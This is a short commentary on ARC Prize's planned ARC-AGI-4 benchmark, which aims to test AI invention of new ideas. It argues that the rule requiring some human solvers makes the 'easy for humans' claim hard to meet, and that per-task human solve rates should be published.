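ARC Prize is developing ARC-AGI-4 and aims to launch it in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it targets what the organisers call the invention gap, with tasks that require creating new ideas rather than applying known ones. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* similarly describes the benchmark's subject as open-ended innovation.

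The organisers acknowledge that AI can now work through open problems exhaustively once someone has stated them formally, and they cite the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. As recently as January, Chollet and colleagues placed machines capable of paradigm-shifting innovation "firmly within the realm of science fiction". The new benchmark will test how far AI still is from that kind of innovation.

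It will also make the "easy for humans" half of ARC Prize's principle harder to meet. Most people can tell when a shape fits a hole, but nearly everyone finds it difficult to come up with a new idea on demand. If ARC Prize keeps its rule that two people out of about ten must solve each task, ARC-AGI-4 could consist largely of tasks that most people fail. A low AI score would then show that models can't yet do what the most inventive testers can, which is a different gap from the one Chollet's definition describes. To show that AI still lacks something regular people have, ARC Prize would need to publish how many people solved each task and the average person's score under the same rules as the AI systems.
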